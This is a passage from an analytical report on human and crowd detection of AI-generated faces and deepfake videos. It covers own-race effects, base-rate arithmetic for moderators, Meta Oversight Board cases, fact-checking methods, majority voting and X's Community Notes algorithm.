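Miller and colleagues trace the problem to StyleGAN2's training photographs, about 69% of which show White people. A GAN tends to reproduce the most common patterns in its training data, so StyleGAN2's White faces could be its most average, which may make them look more familiar and real.

To test part of this account, the researchers had 610 other people rate the White faces on one of 14 attributes, without telling them that any were synthetic. The raters found the synthetic faces more average, more familiar, more attractive and less memorable than the photographs. The participants who had judged authenticity tended to call a face real if it was well proportioned, familiar and hard to remember. All three qualities were more typical of the synthetic faces, so relying on them led participants to the wrong answer. A computer model that combined all 14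 attributes classified 94% of the faces correctly, which shows that the ratings contained enough information to tell the faces apart.

These results explain much about why people accepted the White synthetic faces, but not why hyperrealism was limited to White faces. The raters saw only White faces, so this experiment cannot show whether StyleGAN2's Black or Asian faces were less average. Averageness by itself also had almost no effect on participants' mistakes once the analysis accounted for the other attributes. *Too good to be true* (2026) found that synthetic faces lie closer to the centre of face space, and that super-recognisers were more likely to call a central face synthetic, while ordinary viewers did not use this cue. An average appearance can therefore help viewers detect a synthetic face if they know it is a sign of one.

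Newer experiments suggest that the training data can't be the whole explanation. Gauthier (2026), in *Hyperrealism in AI face detection is context-dependent*, paired poor-quality webcam photographs of real people with faces that ChatGPT-4o generated in a similar style. The two faces in each pair differed in race and gender in one study, with 68 participants, and matched in both in the other, with 101 participants. In both studies, most participants mistook the synthetic faces for real ones, and not only when the faces were White. They made the mistake more often when the pairs matched, although both studies used the same faces.

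Gauthier attributes this to the matched pairs, which made the synthetic faces' more polished look stand out. Participants could see a difference but drew the wrong conclusion, perhaps because they mistook the flaws of a cheap webcam for those of a generator. People who scored well on a general test of object recognition were more likely to interpret the difference correctly. With matched pairs, they also improved faster during the test, without feedback.

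Gauthier presented this work as a conference poster, and the published summary gives neither error rates nor the participants' race. The webcam photographs may also have produced much of the effect. Gauthier's work does show that hyperrealism can occur with faces of several groups and a different generator, and that its strength depends on which faces people see together, but it doesn't prove Miller and colleagues wrong about StyleGAN2.

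Synthetic White faces do not always produce hyperrealism. Sulimani and colleagues found none with White faces from a commercial generator, and Ivory and colleagues found none with diffusion-generated faces from four groups. StyleGAN2's advantage with White faces may therefore not carry over to other generators, so a moderator can't assume that a synthetic picture of a White person is always harder to spot.

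This also makes experiments on viewers harder to interpret. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* notes that perceived race and perceived humanness are hard to separate in generated faces. Miller and colleagues advise researchers to check that their synthetic faces look equally natural across groups before comparing them. This matters less with a crossed design, but most researchers have not used one.

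### Evidence from Asia and Africa

A few studies from outside the United States offer indirect evidence. *VALID* (2023), a paper about virtual avatars, describes an experiment by Saneyoshi and colleagues in which Asian and European participants rated distorted, computer-generated faces. Both groups found the distorted faces of their own race more unpleasant. This suggests that people are more sensitive to flaws in faces of their own group, though finding a face unpleasant is not the same as recognising it as fake.

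Khan, Naeem and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Neurophysiological Responses to Cross-Cultural Deepfake Videos*, asked ten people to judge videos of Asian people speaking Chinese, Asian people speaking English and Middle Eastern people speaking English. The participants did better when they knew the language and when the speaker's ethnic background was similar to theirs. However, the study had no second group of viewers for comparison, so the fakes of people like the participants may have been less convincing to begin with. Ten participants are also too few for a reliable estimate.

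*The effects of race and authenticity on face identification* (Hang, 2024), a student project in Singapore, tested people on real and synthetic Chinese, Malay and Indian faces. Participants struggled to tell the synthetic faces from the real ones. The project's summary reports own-race effects only for memory, and only between synthetic Chinese and synthetic Malay faces, not between any of the real ones. The difference may have come from the generator, which is a reason for caution when using synthetic faces to study the other-race effect.

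Crossed experiments are not especially difficult to run. *The Influence of the Other-Race Effect on Susceptibility to Face Morphing Attacks* (2022) tested only 60 students in Texas, half East Asian and half White, on faces of both groups. Some of the images were morphs, which blend two people's faces into one. But the students judged identity, not whether an image was real. Ivory and colleagues may already have the data for a partial test of authenticity judgements. Their participants included 91 Black and 53 White people, who all judged faces of both groups, but the paper does not break down the results by the race of both viewer and face.

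Nobody appears to have published a crossed experiment in which viewers in Africa judge whether faces are AI-made, or one from Asia large enough to be conclusive. The case for an own-group advantage therefore depends mainly on an experiment with silicone masks and a survey that omits one of the four scores. Both suggest a difference of about five to seven percentage points. The choice of generator seems to matter much more, with a difference of over 30 points in Guo and colleagues' experiment.

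If the moderator's colleague has an advantage, it would come from growing up among faces like the polling clerk's. None of these studies measured that kind of experience.

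## What do these limits mean for content moderators and professional fact-checkers?

The moderator can judge the deputy governor's face only if his video reaches her. Much of what outsiders know about how posts reach moderators comes from the Oversight Board, which reviews content decisions by Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. The Board's rulings on individual posts are binding, and it publishes Meta's answers to its questions. Because it chooses cases that illustrate wider problems, its decisions show ways moderation can fail but can't be used to estimate how often it does.

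### From a report to a decision

A post enters Meta's review system when a user reports it or software flags it. Software also ranks posts for human review, and some never reach a person. A report can close automatically if nobody reviews it within 48 hours and the software has not rated a violation as highly likely, according to the Oversight Board's *Explicit AI Images of Female Public Figures* (2024). The only exception Meta mentioned was child sexual abuse material.

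At Meta, what the company calls at-scale reviewers do most of the human review, applying written rules to large numbers of posts. Specialised teams handle the few posts that Meta escalates. Meta may leave a post up, label it, restrict it to adults or remove it. The person who reported the post can appeal to Meta and then to the Oversight Board, but Meta can close an appeal without anyone reading it.

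The fullest account of this process, the Oversight Board's *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict*, concerns a video of ruined buildings, not a face. In June 2025, during the war between Israel and Iran, a Facebook page posing as a news source shared AI-generated footage of destruction in Haifa. Six users reported the video nine times, but Meta's software did not send it to a reviewer. Other software put it in a queue for outside fact-checkers the same day, but they never got to it because Meta flags more posts than they can check. The video drew more than 700,000 views, and several commenters pointed out that it was made with AI. Meta's policy staff examined it only after the Board took the case, and by then they thought it was too late to add a label. Reviewers who were better at spotting AI-generated video would have made no difference, because no reviewer saw this one while it was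 spreading.

Moderators may fail to remove a fake even when the face is famous and the fakery is obvious. An advertisement on Facebook used an altered video of the Brazilian footballer Ronaldo Nazário to promote an online game. Users flagged it as a scam more than 50 times, and it had over 600,000 views, according to Engadget's *The Oversight Board says Meta isn't doing enough to fight celeb deepfake*. Meta lets only its specialised teams enforce the rule against posing as a famous person to defraud people. It told the Oversight Board that such decisions need extra context, according to the Board's *New Case on Scams Features AI Video of Brazilian Soccer Legend Ronaldo*. In its ruling, the Board suggested that Meta was probably tolerating a lot of fraud to avoid removing a few genuine celebrity endorsements.

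### Laboratory accuracy at scale

Participants in Ivory and colleagues' study caught about 57% of synthetic faces and wrongly called about 26% of photographs synthetic. Suppose reviewers with the same error rates checked every face on a platform where one face in a hundred was synthetic. In a batch of 10,000, they would catch 57 of the 100 synthetic faces, miss 43, and wrongly flag about 2,600 of the 9,900 real ones. Only about 2% of their flags would be right.

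The general rule is easiest to state in odds:

odds that a flagged face is synthetic = odds before anyone looked × (hit rate / false-alarm rate)

For these participants, the ratio in brackets is about 2.2. A flag from one of them therefore roughly doubles the odds that a face is synthetic, from 1 to 99 before the flag to about 2.2 to 99 after it. How much a flag is worth depends heavily on how many synthetic faces there were to begin with:

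| Synthetic faces per 10,000 | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 57 | 2,610 | 2% |
| 1,000 | 570 | 2,370 | 19% |
| 3,000 | 1,720 | 1,850 | 48% |
| 5,000 | 2,870 | 1,320 | 68% |

More accurate viewers would help less than one might expect when synthetic faces are rare. Kim and Kim's phone users caught 84% of synthetic portraits but also flagged about 15% of photographs. If one face in a hundred were synthetic, only about 5% of the faces they flagged would be synthetic. At the same prevalence, reviewers who caught 57% of synthetic faces could flag no more than about six real faces in a thousand if half their flags were to be right.

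Few studies have tested moderators directly, so applying these figures to them is an inference. Ivory and colleagues tested young members of the public, and moderators may have learned useful signs on the job. But years of practice did not make the Sydney passport officers better than students, perhaps because they rarely found out when they were wrong. A moderator whose decisions nobody checks has the same problem. If almost every face she sees is genuine, she may also become reluctant to call any of them synthetic, which would reduce false flags but let more synthetic faces through.

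### Why a real queue is different

Moderators usually check posts that users or software have already flagged. These posts should contain a larger share of synthetic faces than a random sample would, so the lower rows of the table may better match what moderators see.

How much larger that share is depends on why people reported the posts. The user who took the Haifa video to the Board complained about "terrorism acts" and gave no clear sign of knowing that the footage was fake. Such a report is little evidence either way about authenticity. Reports that a face is synthetic may reflect the same errors a moderator would make, because Kramer and colleagues found that different groups of people tend to mistake the same photographs for synthetic faces. If users report a genuine photograph because it looks artificial, it will probably look artificial to the moderator too. Her agreement would then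 be weaker evidence than the formula suggests, because the formula treats her judgement as independent of theirs.

Context can be much better evidence than the face. Meta told the Board that it decides case by case whether an image is AI-generated, using clues in the post and outside sources such as fact-checkers and the press. If one reported picture in ten is synthetic, and a certain hashtag is twenty times as common on synthetic pictures as on genuine ones, the hashtag alone raises the probability that a picture is synthetic from 10% to 69%. If a reviewer as accurate as Ivory and colleagues' participants also thinks the face looks synthetic, and her impression is independent of the hashtag, the probability rises to 83%. However, somebody who wants to deceive people will leave the hashtag out.

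### Two nude images and the role of the press

In a 2024 decision, the Oversight Board compared how Meta handled AI-generated nude images of two women, both public figures. One image resembled a woman from India. The Instagram account that posted it described itself as sharing only AI-generated images of Indian women, and the same post included a picture of her in beachwear that was probably the source. A user reported the nude as pornography. The report and the appeal both closed automatically after 48 hours. Meta removed the image only after the Board selected the case.

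The other image showed an American woman being groped, and a user posted it to a Facebook group for AI creations. Meta's specialists had already removed an identical picture and added it to a Media Matching Service bank. Software converts each image in such a bank into a string of data called a hash, which it uses to find and remove copies. The software therefore removed the copy in the Facebook group without anyone having to recognise the woman again.

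Meta explained that it had banked the American image because media reports showed that it was circulating. It had seen no such reports about the Indian image, which it banked only after the Board asked why it had not done so. Nobody had reviewed the report about the Indian image, so the case is not evidence about whether reviewers could recognise an Indian celebrity. It does show that press coverage can substitute for familiarity with the person depicted, since journalists had in effect told Meta that the American image was a fake of a real woman and was spreading.

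The Board objected that relying on press coverage does not help private people, because journalists seldom cover their cases. The Digital Rights Foundation, a Pakistani organisation, pointed out to the Board that image-matching banks detect only known images, while anyone can easily generate new ones.

The Board recommended that Meta treat context showing that a sexual image is AI-generated as a sign that the person depicted did not consent. It considered presuming that all intimate images are non-consensual, but decided that this would remove too much legitimate content and would not work with Meta's automated tools. The narrower proposal makes sense if the context is a hashtag or a caption. Relying on how the face looks would be risky, because a reviewer who mistook a genuine, consensual photograph for a synthetic one would then also count it as abuse.

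Meta has also removed too much under its rule against sexualised edits. The Washington Examiner's *Meta Oversight Board greenlights ‘satirical’ image of Harris-Walz removed by platform* describes a post that put the faces of Kamala Harris and Tim Walz onto the *Dumb and Dumber* film poster. Facebook took it down as "derogatory sexualized photoshop" and restored it after the user appealed to the Board. Both faces were famous and the edit was obvious, so Meta must have misjudged the meaning of the picture or the scope of the rule.

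### When nobody on the team knows the face

In September 2025 an Instagram user posted an eight-second video of a woman adjusting a tight dress, with her underwear visible in a few frames. The Oversight Board's June 2026 decision, *Reported AI-Generated Sexualized Video*, covers Meta's response. Software flagged the video the next day and two users reported it, but no person reviewed it. One of those users told the Board that someone had made the video with AI to impersonate a friend, who had already closed her account.

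When Meta's specialists finally watched the video, they left it up and restricted it to adults. Meta said it had no indication that the woman was "a real person", because she had not reported it. If she had, the video would have broken the rule against non-consensual intimate imagery. The outcome therefore depended on whether the video imitated a real woman or showed an invented one. Moderators could not have determined this even if they could identify synthetic video perfectly, because the video would be synthetic either way. Somebody had to recognise the woman. Only a friend said they did, and Meta does not accept a friend's word at scale.

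Meta's reason is that it can't reliably check whether such people speak for the person depicted, and that false claims could lead it to remove pictures consenting adults had chosen to share. The Board proposed letting users name "connected accounts", such as trusted friends or relatives, who could report on their behalf. Some members wanted to let any account holder report a person they recognise, at least when that person has no account. Naming friends in advance reduces the risk of false claims, but only helps people who expect to need it. The broader proposal would have covered this woman's friend, but would do less to prevent false claims.

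Even when a victim reports an image, the reviewer may have to make a difficult face comparison. Under the Meta rules in force in 2024, one sign of non-consent was "a visible match" between the person who reported an image and the person in it. To check for this, a reviewer has to match the face of a stranger, possibly from another racial group. Officers and students in the Sydney photograph test missed 29% of such matches when the pictures were taken at different times. A reviewer who made that mistake would turn away a genuine victim. Meta's 2026 wording refers instead to a report from the person depicted, or from somebody with the same name, but a reviewer may still have to work out whether the person reporting is the one in the picture.

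In November 2025, a Facebook user posted a video in which a Labour councillor in Scotland appeared to excuse rape by refugees. According to the Oversight Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views*, the councillor and another person reported it, but nobody at Meta reviewed either report or the appeals that followed. The video looked realistic, but the sound did not quite match her facial movements, which a reviewer could have noticed without knowing her.

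Identifying the video as fake would not by itself have led to its removal. The Board ordered Meta to take it down because it accused refugees as a group of sexual crimes. A majority thought the video did not meet the standard for removal as misinformation and, without that accusation, should have stayed up with a "High Risk AI" label. The bullying rules did not help the councillor either, because they protect public figures less than private people. A councillor can therefore lose the fuller protection given to private people while still being too little known for reviewers to recognise or the international press to notice. The deputy governor is in much the same position.

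On the same day in September 2026, the Board ruled on an altered version of a news outlet's interview with a young Muslim campaigner about women's health. The fake showed her announcing an official health appointment and giving diet advice while eating junk food, according to Meta's *AI-Generated Video of Female Campaigner* (2026). Meta left it up because its rule on unwanted manipulated images did not cover invented conduct. The Board overturned that decision too. *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the two rulings came with nine recommendations.

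When the person in a video is invented, there is no victim to complain and no friend who could recognise them. A page that called itself an "AI narrator" posted a video of a Buddhist monk who seemed to be taking part in a real peace march in the United States, with a link to a page selling subscriptions. Three users reported it as a scam. The post received both automated and human review, and Meta kept it up each time. In the Oversight Board's *Meta Must Bring in New Measures To Better Identify AI Scam Content* (2026), members disagreed over what viewers would understand, not over whether the monk was real. A majority supported keeping the post up because the account disclosed that its content was AI-generated, though they thought the video needed a label. A minority found the disclaimers unconvincing because viewers had to click through to other pages to find them.

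When a fake profile discloses nothing, the account's behaviour may be more informative than the portrait. After the Board questioned Meta about the page behind the Haifa video, Meta investigated and disabled the accounts of three administrators. One had misrepresented its identity and another had broken the rules against artificially boosting engagement. A moderator who suspects that a profile picture is synthetic could likewise check when the account was opened, which other accounts share its administrators, and what it is selling.

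Knowing the depicted person's community can help a reviewer judge harm, even if it doesn't help them spot fakes. The human rights organisation WITNESS gave the Oversight Board the example of a deepfake of a Bangladeshi politician in a bikini, which could do serious damage there but might break no rule elsewhere. The Board also notes that in Pakistan's Kohistan region, an 18-year-old woman's father and uncle reportedly shot her dead after an altered photograph of her with a man went viral. A reviewer looking for nudity would have seen nothing wrong in such a picture. These cases are a stronger reason to want reviewers who know the region than the differences of a few percentage points in the experiments on masks and deepfakes.

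### Removal after the victim's notice

Some governments now set deadlines for platforms to remove intimate images after a complaint. In the United States, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish, or threaten to publish, intimate images of people without their consent, whether the images are genuine or AI-generated. Platforms must remove such images within 48 hours of notification. The Oversight Board cites a 48-hour limit in the United Kingdom and a 24-hour limit in India. Under Meta's procedure in 2024, a report could close automatically if it went unreviewed for 48 hours.

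Because the American law covers both real and synthetic images, the reviewer doesn't have to decide which kind she is looking at. She can focus on who the image shows and whether that person agreed to its publication, and the person who sends the notice will usually know both. For private people, this is much better than having a stranger study the skin texture. But some notices will be false, and a reviewer with a deadline and no way to check them will probably tend to remove the image. This protects genuine victims but also lets dishonest complainants take down lawful pictures.

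A duty that begins with a notice also depends on the victim finding the image. The woman in the Instagram video had closed her account, so she could not easily see what people were posting about her. WITNESS urged Meta not to make victims report the same picture repeatedly, and the Board agreed this could be exhausting and traumatic.

Victims also need to find the right form. The RATI Foundation, an Indian organisation that helps people get such images removed, told the Board in 2024 that it had never heard of Meta's rule on "derogatory sexualized photoshop" and had been reporting the images under other rules. By June 2026 Meta had a special form for intimate images that listed deepfakes separately, but only residents of Texas and Florida could use it. Meta was extending it to the rest of the United States, and the Board wanted deepfakes to have their own category in the ordinary forms used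 worldwide.

None of this would help the deputy governor or the Scottish councillor, since these duties concern intimate images and not invented speeches.

### How fact-checkers work around the face

Professional fact-checkers have more freedom than moderators because they can choose what to investigate, look for evidence outside the platform, and call people. Outside the United States, Meta can label a post and reduce its distribution if fact-checkers give it a rating such as "false" or "altered". In January 2025, Meta announced that it was ending this arrangement in the United States and moving to Community Notes, which users write.

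Moderators and fact-checkers can check a suspicious video without studying the face by looking for earlier copies. The news agency Agence France-Presse had identified a TikTok video as false and AI-generated, and the stills it published were identical to frames in the Haifa post. Anyone who connected the two would not have needed to examine the footage again. But Meta applies a rating only to identical and nearly identical copies, which the Oversight Board thought might explain why the Facebook version never received one. A similar search might have found the campaigner's original interview and immediately exposed the altered version.

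Local knowledge is the other main resource. EFCSN, a European network of fact-checking organisations, describes how its Hungarian member Lakmusz checked a photorealistic AI video of the politician Péter Magyar. Lakmusz noted that the voice did not resemble his and that the gestures were exaggerated. It also identified the publisher as a public figure associated with a network of influencers who support the rival party Fidesz. The video showed Magyar angry about a data leak, which Lakmusz connected with a real incident in November 2025, when the details of 200,000 activists and supporters leaked from his party's app. A moderator abroad might have noticed the gestures but would be unlikely to know about the leak. Fact-checkers in the country may also know a national politician's voice well, so familiarity with more than his face still helped them here.

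A fact-checker could investigate the deputy governor's video without knowing his face or noticing a flaw in it. She might start by searching for frames from the video, in case somebody had taken an old speech and changed the lips. She could compare the lectern and the wall behind him with official photographs of the building where he supposedly spoke. She could also ask a local reporter whether he had been there that day, and ask the electoral office when the polls would close.

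A fact-checker also has to verify the event and the recording separately. During the 2025 war, Israel's foreign minister shared a video of an attack on Evin Prison in Tehran. The attack was real, but forensic analysis later found that the video was probably AI-generated. A fact-checker who confirmed only the attack would probably have passed a fake as genuine. When fakes are common, people can also dismiss inconvenient genuine footage as AI-generated, an advantage researchers call the liar's dividend. The Board saw both kinds of claim during the 2026 crises in Iran and Venezuela, which is another reason to worry about reviewers who flag a quarter of real faces.

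Checking the source and the event may not produce the proof Meta wants. When Meta relies on outsiders to decide whether AI made a video, it looks for a technical basis, such as a detection model's result or a forensic expert's conclusion. A denial from the deputy governor's office and a confirmed closing time would show that the announcement was false, but not how the video was made.

There are also too few fact-checkers, and some countries have no coverage. During the war, Meta had fact-checking partners in Israel and in the Philippines, where the user behind the Haifa post was based, but none in Iran. Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board is fine with leaving manipulated content on Facebook* reports that the Board had already recommended a separate queue for posts that resemble ones fact-checkers have examined, in a 2025 decision about a manipulated protest video. This would save time on recycled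 fakes, but a new video posted on the morning of an election would still have to wait for somebody to make the calls. Voters in the deputy governor's province may have only until noon to learn that the polls are staying open.

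## Can crowds of users correct each other's mistakes?

Thousands of users may see a video of a deputy governor before fact-checkers review it, and some of those users may live in his province. A platform could ask users whether the video is real and go with the majority answer. Whether this beats asking one person depends on how accurate the users are and on whether they make the same mistakes.

### Nine judges

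Imagine that nine users judge a face independently and the group's answer is whichever at least five of them choose. If each user is right with probability p, the probability that the group is right is:

P = Σ C(9, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(9 − k), for k from 5 to 9

C(9, k) is the number of ways to choose k people out of nine, and each term is the chance that exactly k of the nine are right.

| Each judge is right | The majority of nine is right |
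|---|---|
| 20% | 2% |
| 40% | 27% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 73% |
| 80% | 98% |

A majority vote exaggerates whichever tendency the individuals have. According to Kramer and colleagues' statistical model, a typical participant detected 20% of ChatGPT's invented faces, so nine such people voting independently would detect 2%. The same participant accepted 62% of photographs, and a group of nine would accept 77%. Overall accuracy would barely change, from 41% to 40%, but most of the group would have voted for each mistake, and a moderator who saw the votes might trust them more than one person's judgment.

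A platform could flag any face that three users in nine call synthetic, instead of requiring a majority. This lower threshold would help if users are biased towards answering "real" but can still separate the two kinds of face, because synthetic faces would get more "synthetic" votes than photographs. It would not help with Kramer and colleagues' participants, who called 38% of photographs synthetic but only 20% of the synthetic faces, so any threshold would flag a larger share of the photographs than of the synthetic faces.

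Hegeman and Trueblood (2024), in *Recalibrated Wisdom of Crowds in Detection of AI-Generated Images*, explore recalibrating judgements before pooling them. If a platform knew that people usually misjudged a certain kind of face, it could in principle reverse their votes. To learn this, it would need similar faces already known to be real or synthetic, and the correction could become wrong as soon as forgers changed generators.

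### When everybody makes the same mistake

The figures in the table are correct only if the judges' errors are independent, which is unlikely if they grew up among the same faces. Suppose nine people are each right 75% of the time on 70% of faces, but only 25% of the time on the other 30%, which show a group none of them knows well. Each is still right 60% of the time on average, but the majority is right 68% of the time instead of the 73% expected with independent errors.

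The gap between independent judges and judges who share a weakness grows with the size of the crowd. A majority of about a hundred independent judges, each right 60% of the time, would be right about 98% of the time. With the shared weakness, a crowd of any size would be right at most 70% of the time, because adding more people of the same kind makes the majority more likely to be wrong about the remaining faces.

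A mixed crowd can do better. For example, a crowd might have three people from each of three backgrounds, with each background weak on a different 30% of faces. When people from one background have trouble with a face, the other six can outvote them, and the group is right 75% of the time. But if only one of the nine comes from the deputy governor's province, the other eight can outvote that person too.

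The fifty-point difference in the example exaggerates the effect of background. The mask experiment and the American survey suggested own-group differences of about five to seven percentage points. Shared beliefs about what AI-generated faces look like may matter more, since different groups of viewers tend to mistake the same real photographs for synthetic faces.

### Crowds against a detector

In *Deepfake Detection by Human Crowds, Machines, and Machine-informed Crowds*, Groh, Epstein and colleagues (2021) ran an early test with 15,016 participants. They used ten-second clips of unknown actors from the Facebook collection that Lovato and colleagues also used, and compared people with the automated detector that had won the associated contest.

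In the first experiment, each deepfake appeared beside its original. Of the 882 people who judged at least ten pairs, 82% scored higher than the detector's 65%. This comparison favored the participants, because the detector's score came from judging other videos one at a time. In the second experiment, people also judged single clips, and the researchers averaged their confidence that each clip was fake.

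| Participants | Individual accuracy | Accuracy of the crowd's average |
|---|---|---|
| Recruited participants | 66% | 76% |
| Website visitors | 69% | 80% |
| Visitors who judged at least ten videos | 72% | 86% |

The detector was right on 80% of these 50 clips, about the same as the crowds. It was right on only 65% of the full set of 4,000 clips from which the 50 came, so the sample happened to be easier for it than the full set.

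Averaging the visitors' judgments helped, but much less than it would have if their errors had been independent. A thousand independent judges who are each right well over half the time would hardly ever be wrong as a group, but about a thousand visitors judged each clip and the crowd was still wrong on one clip in five. Recruited participants were 8.8 percentage points less accurate on clips that showed somebody with dark skin. There were only 12 such clips, so they may have been harder for other reasons, and the detector also seemed to do worse on them.

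Participants in the second experiment then saw the detector's estimate and could change their answers. Accuracy among recruited participants rose from 66% to 73%, and the average of the revised answers was more reliable than either the crowd's original average or the detector. But when the detector was wrong, it misled many people at once. It gave a deepfake of Kim Jong-un only a 2% chance of being fake, and the share of participants who identified it correctly fell from 56% to 34%. The detector and the fakes are now several years old, but one wrong estimate could still mislead many people whenever a crowd consults a single tool.

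### Pooled judgements of still faces

In *Crowds Improve Human Detection of AI-Synthesised Faces*, Kramer and Cartledge (2024) asked participants to rate on a seven-point scale whether each face was synthetic or real, and then repeat the test. Averaging different people's ratings improved accuracy, especially in larger crowds, but averaging one person's two ratings hardly helped. This makes sense if a person tends to repeat the same mistakes.

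In a second experiment, participants also estimated how many others would agree with them. These estimates allow the use of the "surprisingly popular" method, which picks the answer that receives more votes than people expected. If 40% of a crowd call a face synthetic but the crowd predicted only 25%, the face is labelled synthetic, even though the majority disagreed. The method relies on people with unusual knowledge also knowing that others lack it. Simple majorities did best in small crowds, but this method did better in larger ones. It might give some weight to the deputy governor's neighbours, if they realise that strangers will miss what they have noticed.

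The evidence on crowds is mixed, according to *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*. PsyPost's *Why most people fail to spot AI generated faces* describes one simulation in which pooling judgments helped super-recognisers but not ordinary viewers.

Pooling looks more dependable for identity judgements. Kramer and Javorková (2025), in *Face matching as a majority*, found that following the majority was the best method in all three tests with unfamiliar faces. People usually match strangers' faces correctly well over half the time, so the majority tends to be right. The moderator could sensibly ask a few colleagues whether the man at the lectern matches the official portrait, even if their votes on whether he is synthetic would be of little use.

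### How a majority can lose a fake

In *Beyond Seeing Is Believing*, Soprano, Cioci and Mizzaro (2026) collected ten judgements on each of 96 videos from two research collections and counted a tied vote as "authentic". Three quarters of the videos had altered pictures, altered sound or both. Nearly all the judges lived in the United States.

| | Individuals | Majority of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes detected, AV-Deepfake1M | 45% | 28% |
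| Fakes detected, Trusted Media Challenge | 63% | 56% |
| Genuine videos called fake, either collection | 22.5% | 8% |

With AV-Deepfake1M, the average judge detected fewer than half the fakes. Ten independent judges at that rate would detect 27% by majority vote, almost exactly the actual result. With the other collection, ten independent judges would have detected 71%, but the actual figure was 56%, which suggests that people tended to miss the same videos. They had the most trouble when both the picture and the sound were fake.

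The vote also reduced false alarms, but each collection had only 12 genuine videos, so 8% is a single video. Giving more weight to people who had done well on other videos raised detection to 36% and 67% but also produced more false alarms. The difference from a simple majority vote could be due to chance.

### A forum that suspects too much

Online crowds can mistake genuine media for AI more often than they mistake AI media for genuine. On the Reddit forum r/RealOrAI, people post pictures and videos, not just of faces, and ask whether AI made them. Elmas (2026), in *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May — For Now*, compared the forum's collective verdict with the truth for 285 posts whose submitters knew the answer. The forum was right on 72% of them, while always answering "real" would have scored 58%. It missed 20% of the AI-made posts and called 33% of the genuine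 ones AI. Over the year of the study, the odds that it would call a genuine post AI grew by about 16% a month.

Elmas also took a majority vote among the comments that gave reasons. The vote was right on 65% of posts with one such comment, 45% of posts with three and 85% of posts with four or more. The 45% and 85% figures come from only 20 and 27 posts, respectively. The commenters could read one another's arguments, so their judgements may not have been independent.

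A crowd can also succeed when one member finds the source. Only 4% of the comments that gave reasons cited evidence such as an earlier copy of the picture, but 21% of the forum's automatic summaries of whole discussions did. Elmas concludes that discussion brings out the best evidence. Most of those summaries concerned posts whose origin nobody had confirmed, so they can't be used to measure how much tracing sources improved accuracy. But a single resident who found the deputy governor's original speech could prove that someone had altered it, whereas votes on whether his face looked real could not.

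### A model of friends correcting friends

Lovato and colleagues built a mathematical model of how people who see through a fake might correct those who don't. They adapted it from models of infectious disease, but in their model a deceived person recovers only when a contact who is not deceived corrects them.

The model has two equal classes of users, which could stand for younger and older people. Most users have few contacts, but a few have very many. Half of each class connects mainly with its own class, and the other half connects with both classes at random. Each deceived contact deceives a user at a rate λ that depends on the user's class. Each undeceived contact corrects a deceived user at a rate γ, the same for everybody.

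In the simplest version, all users have the same λ, have n contacts each and mix evenly. If x is the share of users who are deceived, it changes at this rate:

dx/dt = λ × n × x × (1 − x) − γ × n × x × (1 − x) = (λ − γ) × n × x × (1 − x)

The first term counts undeceived users whom deceived contacts persuade, and the second counts deceived users whom undeceived contacts correct. The fake eventually deceives everybody if λ is larger than γ, and disappears if λ is smaller. No middle level is stable, because everyone who falls for the fake also stops correcting others.

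With two classes of users, a fake can persist at an intermediate level, deceiving some users without taking over. Lovato and colleagues give an example in which λ is 1 for the first class and 2 for the second, and γ is 1.7. The fake would die out in the first class if it were isolated, but would take over the second. When the classes are connected, the less susceptible users keep correcting some of the others. Susceptible users whose contacts are mostly like them are most at risk, because many of those contacts will be deceived too.

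The researchers then add another fake with the two rates reversed, so each fake easily deceives a different class. Well-connected users are likely to meet both fakes. If their contacts come from both classes, some will probably see through whichever fake deceived them, a benefit the researchers call "herd correction". A mixed circle can harm users with few contacts, because it makes them more likely to meet the fake that deceives them most easily, and they have few people to correct them afterwards.

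Lovato and colleagues did not measure the rates used in their model. Their survey found small differences between groups, but in the model one class is deceived at twice the rate of the other. Survey participants did not correct each other, and the network is simulated. The model also assumes that every undeceived contact is equally able and willing to correct people, and that users accept corrections equally readily from both classes.

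The model's most doubtful assumption may be that every correction is right. Nobody in the model mistakes a genuine video for a fake, but r/RealOrAI made that mistake with a third of genuine posts. In practice, someone with many suspicious friends would receive false corrections as well as true ones. The researchers call the model stylised and want to test it on real networks.

### How Community Notes chooses a note

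In Community Notes, which X introduced in 2021, a contributor writes a note about a misleading post and others rate whether it is helpful. X shows the note to everyone only if it gets good ratings from people who usually disagree with each other, so a simple majority is not enough.

X has published its algorithm. The basic version predicts each rating as a sum:

rating = overall average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

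The software looks for the values that best fit all the ratings. A note's helpfulness score stays low if only one side likes it, because the viewpoint term can account for the good ratings. The score rises when both sides like the note, since viewpoint can't account for that agreement. X displays the note once its score passes a threshold.

The software estimates raters' viewpoints from their past ratings, and in practice these viewpoints largely follow political divisions. It has no information about where raters grew up or whose faces they know. Two Americans who disagree about every election may have never seen the deputy governor, and both may believe that smooth skin means an image is AI-generated. Their agreement makes a partisan motive less likely but does not rule out a shared mistake. The rule could even hide local knowledge. If the people who know the deputy governor's face are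 mostly his supporters, a note that only they rate as helpful may never appear.

### Notes on AI-made images and videos

Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026), in *The Synthetic Media Shift*, analysed about 152,000 notes on misleading images and videos, written between January 2021 and January 2026. Most of the notes concerned genuine pictures with misleading captions. About 16% of the notes on images and 13% of the notes on videos concerned AI-made material, though not only faces.

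| | Median time to first note | Posts where raters reached agreement on a note | Notes rated helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-made images | 11.7 hours | 31% | 69% |
| Miscaptioned images | 9.4 hours | 28% | 67% |
| AI-made videos | 11.3 hours | 36% | 81% |
| Miscaptioned videos | 9.1 hours | 30% | 71% |

Raters can also agree that a note is unhelpful, and X then does not display it. The last column presumably covers only notes on which raters agreed. If so, X displayed a note on roughly a fifth of the AI-made images that attracted one, and on three tenths of the videos. For half of the AI-made videos, more than 11 hours passed before anyone even wrote a note. Chrysidis and colleagues cite earlier research that found no significant fall in engagement after X introduced notes everywhere, probably because the notes arrive too late.

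Raters agreed more often about AI-made videos than about miscaptioned ones. Chrysidis and colleagues suggest that visible flaws and outside verification tools make notes on AI-made videos easier to check. Another reason may be that the most convincing fakes are missing from the data, which include only posts that somebody had written a note about.

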